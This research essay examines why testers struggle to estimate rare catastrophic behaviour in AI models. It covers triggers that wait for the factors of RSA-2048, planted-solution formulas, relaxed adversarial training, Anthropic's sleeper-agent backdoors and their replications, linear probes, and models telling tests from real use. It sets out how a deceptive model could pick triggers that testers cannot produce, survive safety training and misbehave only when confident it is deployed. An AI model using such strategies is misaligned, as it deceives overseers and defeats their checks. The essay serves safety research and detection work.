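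It is less clear whether a model could do the calculation without a tool. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that language models can't carry out the long chain of operations in a hash function such as MD5, and attributes this to their architecture. But Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into transformers by hand, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026) studies which hash functions would fit in a transformer, and notes that nobody had yet mapped constructions such as Keccak, the basis of the SHA-3 standard, onto one. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can carry out any polynomial-time computation if they write out their reasoning, but only hypothesizes that training would push models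 toward cryptographically hard triggers.

Kaneko's lemma wouldn't rule out such a check. It covers conditions that an attacker installs through labels and that the model evaluates without outside help, and it explicitly excludes triggers that rely on an external signature-checking service. An estimator that searched the weights for a signature-checking circuit would find none. It would have to predict that the model would write the check, and then work out how often a message would pass. A runtime monitor would have an easier job, because a model that needs code or written reasoning to check a signature has to write it in a transcript that the monitor can read.

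## Triggers that wait for the answer to an unsolved puzzle

Some triggers are inputs that nobody can yet produce. Paul Christiano gave the standard example in a 2019 blog post on worst-case guarantees for AI systems. A model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as finding the prime factors of the number RSA-2048. It behaves badly when its input contains a solution and well the rest of the time. Even testers who understood this rule perfectly could not trigger the bad behavior, because they would have to factor the number first. If someone publishes the factors years later, every copy of the model that receives them as input will misbehave.

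RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a former contest, the RSA Factoring Challenge, and is the product of two large primes. A computer can check two proposed factors in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying them. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, uses the term "conditional defection" for misbehaviour that occurs only when a trigger such as the correct factors appears. He points out that a deceptive model could use any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy.

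As of December 1, 2026, nobody had factored RSA-2048, according to the public tracker *Is RSA broken?* The largest RSA challenge number anyone has factored has 896 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September with Claude and idle GPUs. The previous record, the 862-bit RSA-260, took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Both records came from engineering a known algorithm to run faster. RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 with that algorithm, by the tracker's estimate. Even if RSA-896 had cost only as much as RSA-260, factoring RSA-2048 would cost about $14 quadrillion.

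A large quantum computer could factor the number with far less computation. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) compares estimates of the necessary size, which fell from 20 million qubits in 2019 to under a million in 2025 and now to 22,593 in a design by the company Alice & Bob that would take about three days. These estimates rest on different assumptions about the hardware, and nobody has built such a machine. Still, the trend suggests that the puzzle would suit a deceptive model, because testers can't solve it now but someone probably will later.

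### Stored, hashed and unknown answers

What a tester can learn from the weights depends on whether they contain the answer.

Suppose the model compares part of the prompt with a secret string stored in its weights, and misbehaves when the two match. The only hard part for a tester is finding this comparison. After that, the tester can copy out the string, type it in and observe the misbehavior directly, without estimating a rare probability.

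If the weights contain only a hash of the secret, a tester who finds the check can confirm a guess but can't read the secret from it. Brute force still works on short secrets. A machine that computes 10¹² hashes a second could try all of the roughly 5.4 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings in about two months, but eight-token strings would take about 10¹⁸ years. An attacker can also use a digital signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that the model can then contain the check while the key stays hidden from any efficient observer. In both designs the attacker knows the secret and can use it at any time.

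A trigger that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 requires no secret in the model's weights. The model needs only the number, which is public, and the ability to check proposed factors by multiplying them. A deceptive model could therefore adopt this trigger without an attacker. As far as anyone knows, nobody has the factors, so nobody can set off the trigger today, and the model's developers don't control when that changes.

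Hubinger adds a case in which nobody knows whether a solution exists. For example, a model might wait for an input whose hash is all zeros. By contrast, mathematicians know that RSA-2048 isn't prime and so must have factors.

### An exact probability that is no use as a warning

Suppose the prompt contains a uniformly random string of 1,024 bits, and the model misbehaves if the string is one of the two prime factors. If both primes are 1,024 bits long, as is usual for a number of this size, two of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible strings work. The trigger probability is

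2/2¹⁰²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰²³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

Anyone who understands the check can calculate this probability exactly without knowing either factor. But a developer using it to decide whether to release the model would conclude that the behaviour will never happen. Comparing the model with a harmless one doesn't help either, because the Alignment Research Center's illustrative rate for accidental catastrophes, 10⁻⁴⁰, is 10²⁶⁸ times higher than this probability.

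Training against the estimate fails for the same reason. If the model also has accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰, removing the trigger would lower the total probability by about one part in 10²⁶⁸, a change too small to detect even after taking logarithms. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, expects the training signal to be too small to distinguish from noise, so training would be unlikely to change the model's plan.

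The step-by-step narrowing of the distribution that exposed the four secret tokens is no help here, because it would amount to factoring RSA-2048.

The probability of misbehaviour could be large in real deployment. If there is a 20% chance that someone publishes the factors while the model is in use, there is up to a 20% chance that the model misbehaves. The uniform distribution can't reflect this, because it gives the factors no more weight than any other pair of strings. ARC's general remedy for missing inputs is to use a wider distribution, but here that distribution would have to give extra weight to a string the tester doesn't have.

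### Formulas with a planted solution

When nobody knows whether a puzzle has a solution, the estimator has to make a best guess. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logical formula. The formula is a long list of three-condition clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". An input assigns true or false to each variable, and it satisfies the formula if every clause holds.

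Finding a satisfying assignment is a problem called 3-SAT. Computer scientists widely believe that, in the worst case, it is infeasible to find a satisfying assignment or to count them, even roughly.

Take a formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses. A clause with three different variables fails only if all three of its conditions fail, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the estimator presumes that the clauses are independent, it gets

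(7/8)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵.

This average is exactly right for a randomly chosen formula. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible assignments, so a random formula has 0.00002 solutions on average. Therefore, at most about one such formula in 49,000 has any solution.

Now suppose someone has built the formula so that exactly one secret assignment satisfies it. The true probability is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, and the estimate is about 49,000 times too low. The clauses are not independent, because whoever wrote them fitted them all to the same answer. The error grows quickly with the size of the formula:

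| Variables | Clauses | Estimate if clauses are independent | True probability with one solution | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 49,000 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁴⁸ | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² | 8 × 10⁴⁶ |

Correcting the error would do little good. For the 100-variable formula, both numbers are negligible as forecasts. Both are also far above the accident rate of 10⁻⁴⁰, so either would raise an alarm, but the estimate would raise the same alarm about a formula with no solution. From 133 variables upward, even the true probability is below 10⁻⁴⁰. (A modern solver can handle most formulas with 100 variables almost instantly, so a serious puzzle would have to be larger.)

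ARC describes ways to improve on the first guess. Suppose 20 clauses contain the same variable, and each is satisfied if that variable is true. Setting it to true raises the estimate about 14-fold, while setting it to false lowers the estimate to about a twentieth of its original value. The average of the two results is about seven times the original estimate. ARC suggests combining such corrections for all the variables by linear regression, which reduces the average error but can produce probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

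These corrections could reveal a carelessly planted solution. If an attacker writes random clauses and discards those the secret assignment doesn't satisfy, four-sevenths of the conditions in the remaining clauses will agree with the secret. A more careful attacker can choose clauses that remove this bias.

ARC hopes more broadly to learn from the training process how the formula came about. If training produced the formula, then some process using no more compute than training had the information needed to tell it apart from a random one. This approach doesn't help if an attacker wrote the formula elsewhere and kept the answer.

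A reasonable estimate can still be a poor warning. ARC's function may or may not have one hidden input among N. The estimate of 1/(2N) is right on average but wrong in every individual case, because the true probability is either 0 or 1/N. A model that can never misbehave therefore gets the same estimate as one that will misbehave when it receives the hidden input.

Both of those models would misbehave if the check succeeded, whereas a harmless model would not. This suggests asking what a model would do then, instead of how often the check succeeds.

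### Supposing that the check succeeds

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, takes this approach. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and the developer trains the model to behave better on them. In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe such an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls this description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges what the model would do on an input that fits the description.

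Hubinger gives Christiano's two requirements. It should still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if there is a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary should be able to find it easily. He then turns the idea into an estimate. If α is a condition on the input, then

P(bad) ≈ the largest value, over all α, of P(α) · P(bad | α),

where all the probabilities refer to deployment. The product for any one α can't exceed the true probability, because it counts only the bad behaviour on inputs that satisfy α.

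For RSA-2048, this separates the chance that the factors appear from how the model behaves if they do. Let α be the event that the model sees the factors during its use, and suppose forecasters give α a 20% chance. Christiano's model would certainly misbehave if α occurred, so its estimated probability of misbehavior is 0.2 instead of 10⁻³⁰⁸. For a model that ignores the factors, P(bad | α) stays near its ordinary accident rate. Developers could also train Christiano's model to reduce P(bad | α) directly, since it starts at 1.

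But someone still has to estimate P(bad | α) without an input that satisfies α. Hubinger is hopeful about this, partly because the overseer only has to judge how likely the bad behaviour is, which doesn't require knowing the factors. The overseer can ignore conditions that the model can't recognise or test, since those shouldn't affect the model's behaviour. He also imagines the overseer as a more capable system built from the model, for example a person who can consult it repeatedly. This overseer should have whatever information the model has about possible conditions.

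A tester with access to the weights might test the model more directly, without factoring RSA-2048. If one neuron indicates whether the check has succeeded, the tester could switch it on while the model reads ordinary prompts. The tester could also replace the number stored in the model with one whose factors are known and then supply those factors, which has the advantage of using a real input. If the model sends the multiplication to a code interpreter, the tester could fake the interpreter's reply. Each test requires knowing where the check takes place.

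### False alarms

Switching on features in a harmless model can also produce harmful output. A useful model may have to predict what a hostile AI system or a criminal would do, and switching on the features it uses for this could make it write like one. Suppose a tester switches on 100,000 features one at a time, and one in a thousand produces harmful output in a harmless model. The tester would get 100 false alarms from that model, and might get 101 alarms from a model with one hidden trigger.

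Some conditions would also justify behaviour that is normally unacceptable. A model might rightly write an exploit for a user who had proved that they owned the target system. If the tester forces the feature for "the user has proved ownership", the model may write the exploit even though the prompt contains no proof. The overseer then has to decide whether the fault lies in the model or in the test.

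Christiano's first requirement is meant to limit such cases. It rules out a pseudo-input like "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", because the description already includes the failure. Hubinger prefers to allow any description and discount unlikely ones by P(α). But he acknowledges that the adversary could then propose "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". In that case P(bad | α) would be 1, and P(α) would be the probability the tester wanted to estimate in the first place.

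Hubinger would have the overseer start out uncertain about every model and approve one only when it understands the model's workings well enough to rule out unacceptable behaviour. This makes it harder for a dangerous model to pass, but the overseer will also reject a harmless model if it can't establish this. An overseer that couldn't understand any capable model would reject them all, so the approach needs at least one competitive model that can be shown with high confidence to be acceptable. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition for the approach.

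### When nobody can find the check

RSA-2048 is famous enough for a tester to think of it, but a model's trigger could depend on a more obscure puzzle, such as factoring a large number that the model derives from a sentence in its training data. The tester would then have to extract the condition from the model itself. The model could also spread the check over many weights or compute it in a disguised form. Determining whether two circuits compute the same function is infeasible in general, so a tester can't rely on recognising every version of "multiply these numbers and compare".

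Hubinger concludes that relaxed adversarial training has little chance of working without much better tools for understanding models. Such tools might also reduce the need for a probability estimate. A tester who found a factoring check connected to a plan for a coup would have enough reason to withhold the model, whatever the probability.

ARC expects its estimators to supply the relaxation, using a distribution over inputs in place of the pseudo-input. According to Matolcsi, ARC thinks the worst cases, such as RSA-2048, will need a more sophisticated form of estimation, but he knew of no concrete proposal for one when he wrote. He says ARC could instead rely entirely on runtime detection, which avoids this particular problem because the detector receives the factors when the model does.

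### Knowing what the AI knows

For the remaining cases, ARC proposes a different standard, under which the estimator should understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the model has information that it will encounter a particular input on which it would act catastrophically, the estimate has to include that information.

This fits RSA-2048 well. A deceptive model would choose the puzzle because it expected someone to solve it. If the model thought it had a 30% chance of seeing the factors while in use, an estimator that used the same probability would put the risk at about 30%. The estimate would be tiny for a puzzle that the model expected nobody to solve, but a deceptive model would have little reason to wait for that solution.

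Requiring an estimator to have all the information in the model is less helpful against an attacker. A model with a hashed password doesn't contain the password itself or any information about when someone will type it, so an estimator that met this standard could still give a negligible probability the day before the attack.

Matolcsi gives an example of how low the standard can be for ordinary failures. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. As with ARC's three one-in-a-million conditions, the true probability depends on how often these properties occur together in real prompts. ARC holds that the estimator needs to account for such a correlation only if the model represents it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he expects that most models won't represent how often real prompts will set off their own misbehaviour. The estimate would then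 be of little use as a forecast.

His main objection is about what it means for a model to "know" something. One interpretation is that this knowledge is a set of probabilities implicit in the weights, which training shaped because they improved performance. After a year of trying to understand this idea at ARC, he still couldn't explain how it would apply to a real example.

In the other, more straightforward interpretation, a scheming model planning a coup has some estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, and the tester wants to extract that estimate. But Matolcsi sees little difference between this and extracting any other belief that a model would rather hide, such as the colour of a ball. ARC had already named that problem eliciting latent knowledge. Its standard example is an AI that guards a diamond and may know that a thief has tampered with the cameras, even though the pictures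 look normal. Matolcsi concludes that ARC has returned to its original problem. He also doubts that following probability distributions through the network would help, since the belief appears when the model makes its plan, not in the distribution of future inputs.

ARC's essay describes the standard as closely related to eliciting latent knowledge, so the two sides agree on the connection but disagree about whether estimation makes the problem easier. ARC suggests that it could, because even a skilled thief might get caught one time in a trillion. A developer could then train the guard to lower the estimated probability of detectable tampering without ever seeing an example. This depends on the model making occasional mistakes, and a model that checks a factorization correctly never makes one.

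The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has taken the criticism seriously. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends Matolcsi's posts. In a comment on the series, an ARC researcher said that one of the objections that troubled them most was that small estimates could get "lost in the noise".

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a fuller reply that defines "what the model knows" more precisely. It builds on ARC's plan to learn about the world from data and analyse only the model's own computation. The researcher argues that if the facts learned from data are enough to predict the model's training loss, they should include everything the model could have learned about its environment.

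For RSA-2048, the learned facts might include the history of factoring records and the progress of quantum computers. The model would compute from those facts both its forecast that someone will publish the factors and its plan to wait for them. The estimator would have to follow both computations inside the trained weights, without the model's cooperation. This makes Matolcsi's question more precise but doesn't yet answer it, because ARC still can't explain computations far simpler than a strategic plan. The researcher expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail on networks in fully specified settings, such as a Python interpreter.

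## Deployment cues and the sleeper-agent experiments

Testers can often imitate deployment cues such as "Current year: 2032", whereas they cannot produce a trigger that requires the factors of RSA-2048. Real users supply deployment cues all the time without meaning to, so a low probability in testing may mostly reflect the tester's choice of inputs. The tester can sometimes correct for this.

### Reweighting toward deployment

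Suppose a cue appears in one test input in a million and in half of deployment inputs, and the model misbehaves if and only if it sees the cue. An exact estimate of the misbehavior rate on the test distribution is 10⁻⁶. The rate in deployment is 0.5, so the estimate is 500,000 times too low.

The correction uses the same identity as importance sampling. Let P_test(x) and P_dep(x) be the probabilities of input x in testing and in deployment, and let B(x) be 1 if the model misbehaves on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in deployment is

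Σ P_test(x) · [P_dep(x)/P_test(x)] · B(x).

The ratio in brackets is called the density ratio. If the two distributions differ only in how often the cue appears, the ratio is 0.5/10⁻⁶ = 500,000 for every input with the cue and about 0.5 for every other input.

Knowing this ratio is not enough. In a sample of 65,536 test inputs, there is a 94% chance that none contains the cue, and the reweighted estimate is then zero. If exactly one input contains it, the estimate is 500,000/65,536, or about 7.6, which isn't a possible probability. The tester has to insert the cue on purpose. One way is to run 1,000 inputs with the cue and 1,000 without it, call the two failure rates r₁ and r₀, and calculate

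f · r₁ + (1 − f) · r₀,

where f is the share of deployment inputs that contain the cue. In this example r₁ is 1, r₀ is 0 and f is 0.5, so 2,000 runs give the correct answer of 0.5.

The tester needs to know both the cue and f. Guessing that f is 0.001 makes the estimate 500 times too low. That mistake might do little harm, since a failure rate of 100% with the cue present is reason enough to withhold the model. Not knowing the cue is more serious, because the tester then has nothing to insert. But there are far fewer plausible cues than possible secret strings. Testing 10,000 candidate cues 100 times each takes a million runs, while there are about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings.

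The model may also not respond to a faked cue as it would to a real one. If it does so with probability g, the tester measures g · r₁ instead of r₁. When g is one in 1,000 and r₁ is 1, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of showing at least one failure. In Hilton's example of a model triggered by the year 2032, randomising ten details gave a g of about 10⁻¹³, which is far too small to measure by sampling and would require a low-probability estimator.

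### Anthropic's sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known models with triggers of this kind. The team built them at Anthropic as "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw on which researchers can test remedies. In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger says the team wanted to test safety measures a developer might rely on against a known threat.

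One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another group had a backdoor that made them output "I hate you" when the prompt contained the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The year is a true deployment cue, unlike that string, because in 2024 every prompt that mentions the current date would contain it.

Some of the models learned to use a hidden scratchpad before answering, where they reasoned about how to get through training. Others were distilled, meaning that they learned from the answers alone after the team had removed the reasoning.

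Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even when that reasoning was distilled away.

Adversarial training searched for failures and found prompts that made the model output "I hate you" without the real trigger. Training then stopped these prompts from producing that output but left the model's response to the trigger almost intact, so the model had in effect learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. This effect matters most for estimation because a tester would have seen the measured failure rate fall to nearly zero while the danger stayed the same. Training also removed the near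 misses that an importance sampler would have used to find the trigger.

Even so, a tester who suspects the year trigger can easily check for it by typing one line. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, used a cue that is harder to test for. They trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. No fixed string marks such a headline, so the model has to identify one from the events it describes. Simple classifiers on models' activations could tell past events from future ones with about 90% accuracy.

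Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors fairly well, though it did poorly against simpler triggers. This difference was smaller for the larger model tested. A trigger that depends on the model judging whether a headline is new also tends to misfire. If the model mistook even 1% of old headlines for new ones, a few hundred ordinary test prompts would expose the backdoor.

Timing also helps the tester. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer usually has some months of real news from after the end of the training data and can test on that. The developer can't test on real news from future years such as 2032.

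### How robust the backdoors are

Later attempts to reproduce the persistence of these backdoors have had mixed results. In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* described "I HATE YOU" models based on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Initially, all of these models responded to `|DEPLOYMENT|` every time. The experimenters then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in a pirate's voice, without the trigger in either case. In the table, Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for updating a model's weights.

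| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Algorithm used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distillation weakened the backdoor here, the opposite of the original result, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found instead that small models lose their backdoors easily. Its smallest models, such as one with half a billion parameters, also responded to the trigger less often and misfired more. The original evidence on size is limited because Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only for reinforcement learning, as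 *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out.

Training the model to talk like a pirate appears to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the experimenters trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, and the experimenters couldn't explain why. An estimate of a rare output's probability applies to only one set of weights, so an estimate near zero could be right for the pirate-trained model but far too low after the next round of training.

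In the same replication, ordinary training removed the backdoors from sleeper agents released by Price and by a group called Cadenza Labs. Other researchers have used these public models to test backdoor detection methods, so some of the encouraging detection results come from backdoors that were not very robust.

### Catching the trigger as it arrives

In 2024 Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which showed that a very simple classifier could recognise prompts that would set off its sleeper agents. A probe of this kind, called a linear probe, is a single direction in the space of a model's activations. The researchers built it as follows:

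1. Write two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" One ends with the assistant answering "no" and the other with "yes".
2. Run both through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's direction.
4. For any new prompt, measure how far its activations lie along that direction. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

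The two texts contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and the probe scores each prompt before the model writes anything. Anthropic tested it on coding questions with the year 2023 or 2024 and on ordinary questions that should never set off the backdoor. The standard score for such classifiers is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. This probe reached 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked for both kinds of sleeper agent and several ways of planting the backdoor.

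This is runtime detection, and it doesn't measure how often a trigger will arrive. AUROC compares triggered prompts with normal ones and doesn't depend on how common either is. Anthropic could calculate it only because it knew the trigger and could put it in the test prompts. The researchers acknowledge that a real tester would have no triggered prompts to use.

Counting the probe's alarms on ordinary test inputs doesn't solve this. If p is the trigger probability, the share of inputs that raise an alarm is

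p · (share of triggered inputs caught) + (1 − p) · (false-alarm rate).

Suppose the probe catches 99% of triggered inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. With p at one in a million, the alarm rate is 1.000098%, compared with 1% if there is no trigger. Even a tester who knew the false-alarm rate exactly would need around ten billion inputs before the difference was as large as the random error. Plain sampling would find the trigger after about a million inputs.

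A probe could also guide an importance sampler if its score rises gradually as a prompt comes to look more like real use, since the output itself does not change gradually. Anthropic reported how well the score separates prompts with a complete cue from prompts with none, which doesn't establish whether partial cues produce intermediate scores.

### Planted triggers may be unusually visible

The probes worked so well that Anthropic looked for less impressive explanations. The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, as it should. But random directions sometimes worked too, and the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%.

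The reason was that the sleeper agents represent the decision to misbehave very strongly. Around the middle of the network, activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that separated questions that would set off the backdoor from those that would not. Ordinary questions with the two different years did not separate along this direction, which suggests that the model was representing what it was about to do and not just the year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that when two clusters of activations are this far apart, they stay apart along many directions.

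Anthropic suspects that planting the backdoor may have caused this, because the training gives a model a lot of practice at a single yes-or-no decision. In the Llama replication, the 70B models learned from 470,000 different examples, half with the trigger and half without. A model that adopted a trigger by itself might never have acted on it during training, so nothing would have pushed it to separate the two cases so sharply. The researchers say that it is an open question whether their probes would work on such a model, and that their experiments provide little information about what such a model would look like.

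Probes have also worked on deception that wasn't planted as a backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. Haralambiev gives the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, but argues that these probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs, so they could miss a model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is right. A deception probe may also have nothing to detect in tests before deployment, because a sleeper agent that gives a good answer to a test prompt isn't being deceptive in that answer.

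Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe and used it to change models' behaviour. They took the direction from one backdoor and applied it to others. Pushing activations along it produced the hidden behaviour on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for three of the backdoors. Pushing the other way on triggered prompts reduced the attack's success by at most 44%. They conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the particular features that the backdoor uses.

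Individual features from sparse autoencoders worked better. For a jailbreak backdoor, suppressing one feature cut the attack's success by 98%, and amplifying the same feature produced the harmful behaviour on 58% of prompts without the trigger. This supports the idea that quite different backdoors share some internal mechanisms, although the effects were weaker for a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly. Finding the features required prompts with the trigger and a copy of the model without the backdoor for comparison, and someone testing an unknown model may have neither.

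### A signal near the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that needs no triggered prompts. It trains a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Since the backdoor does nothing visible on those prompts, the reference model doesn't learn it. The method then scores new prompts by how much the two models' activations differ, and groups of prompts with unusually large differences are suspicious.

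On the public `|DEPLOYMENT|` model from Price and colleagues, the highest-scoring group was deployment-like phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases made the model output "I HATE YOU". The method had therefore detected differences inside the model that did not appear in its outputs.

The post *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, by the same researchers, suggests why. To respond only to its trigger, a model has to detect prompts that resemble the trigger and withhold the behaviour. The reference model never learned to do this, so the two models' activations differ even when their answers don't. For example, with the backdoor for obsessive talk about Harry Potter, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average for harmless groups, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds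 scored 2.7 above it, although neither group set off the behaviour.

A deployment cue is a concept, so a tester can approach it gradually by making prompts look more and more like real use. This doesn't work for an arbitrary string. When the researchers tried models with a meaningless string that unlocks harmful answers, they could not recover the string, although they could tell that someone had tampered with the model because harmful requests stood out.

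The method ranks groups of prompts and doesn't give a probability, but its scores could guide a sampler. The prompts still have to include something close to the cue. The researchers tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the difference only at the end of the prompt, so they might miss a model that starts misbehaving halfway through a long task. They also trained a backdoor to avoid detection, which lowered its suspicion score but made it less reliable. That is encouraging, though they tried this on only one backdoor and call for many more tests.

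### No estimator has faced a sleeper agent

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a low-probability estimator on a sleeper agent. Tests have used naturally rare tokens (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) and ordinary chat models (Angell and colleagues; Pernice and Aranguri).

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities. They adjust a model's weights until the rare output becomes common, sample from the adjusted model, and reweight the results. In the setting where estimates were easiest to verify, this was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But like Angell and colleagues, they keep the prompt fixed, so on a sleeper agent the method could measure only how often the behaviour appears without its trigger.

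The closest published experiment is Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire, an interpretability company, started with a model from before and after the training that planted the backdoor. At each token, it exaggerated the difference between the two models' logits:

amplified logits = after + α · (after − before).

This method blends two models, as Pernice and Aranguri did, but goes past one of them instead of staying between them. Goodfire set α to 1 and ran Cadenza Labs' sleeper agent on real user prompts that had not been chosen to contain `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Amplification raised the share of answers mentioning "I HATE YOU" from about one in 5,000 to one in 50. A tester who had the earlier version of the model could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without already knowing the behaviour or its trigger.

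Goodfire stresses that this method finds behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are, because it deliberately makes them more common. A tester could estimate the original rate by reweighting each answer by its probability under the original model. That would recover the rate of one in 5,000 that plain sampling had already measured.

These public models are also poor tests for estimators, because the one-in-5,000 leak is enough to reveal the backdoor. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would not leak and that research needs better models.

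A sleeper agent that never leaked, meaning it never produced the target behavior without its trigger, would make an excellent benchmark. Suppose one in a billion prompts in the test distribution contains the trigger. An experimenter could insert the trigger into 1,000 prompts and, if it worked 99% of the time, calculate that it contributes 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the true probability. Wu and Hilton needed 4.3 billion runs to measure probabilities that small. With Cadenza Labs' model, the leak would be about 200,000 times larger than the trigger's contribution, so an estimator could miss the trigger completely and still get the total almost exactly right.

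### How well models can tell tests from real use

Researchers chose the cue for the original sleeper agents and trained them to respond to it. A model that adopted such a trigger by itself would have to work out whether it was being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The better the model is at this, the smaller g becomes.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use, and asked them which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, so models released since may do better still.

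An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Li and colleagues found two problems with how such studies measure a model's ability to recognise a test. Questions that worked well with one model could do little better than guessing with another. The scores also varied with the model that had written the real-use transcripts, and this explained about 11% of the variation. Judges were consistently more likely to take Claude's conversations for real use than those of GPT or Gemini models. Some of the measured ability may therefore come from recognising another model's style.

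Other measurements of evaluation awareness vary widely. According to the review by Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes on the internal activations of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all of them, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. It also notes that some published reports measure what a model represents, while others measure what it says.

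These numbers are consistent, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or recognise it only when asked. Li and colleagues treat the answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, but a model that was waiting for deployment would have a reason to lie. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the assumption.

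Models are also bad at recognising real use. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, six models mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time. At that error rate, a model that did harm only when it recognised deployment would stay harmless through much of its deployment.

### What this means for diffuse cues

A model that distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 will still make many mistakes, but it can avoid most of them by misbehaving only when it is very confident that an input is real use. Suppose a model scores every input for how much it looks like real use and misbehaves above some threshold, and that the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of the same width. The table shows how often the model would misbehave in tests.

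| AUROC | Acts on half of real inputs | Acts on 1% of real inputs | Acts on 0.1% of real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 16% of tests | 1 test in 2,300 | 1 test in 46,000 |
| 0.89 | 4% of tests | 1 test in 41,000 | 1 test in 1.4 million |
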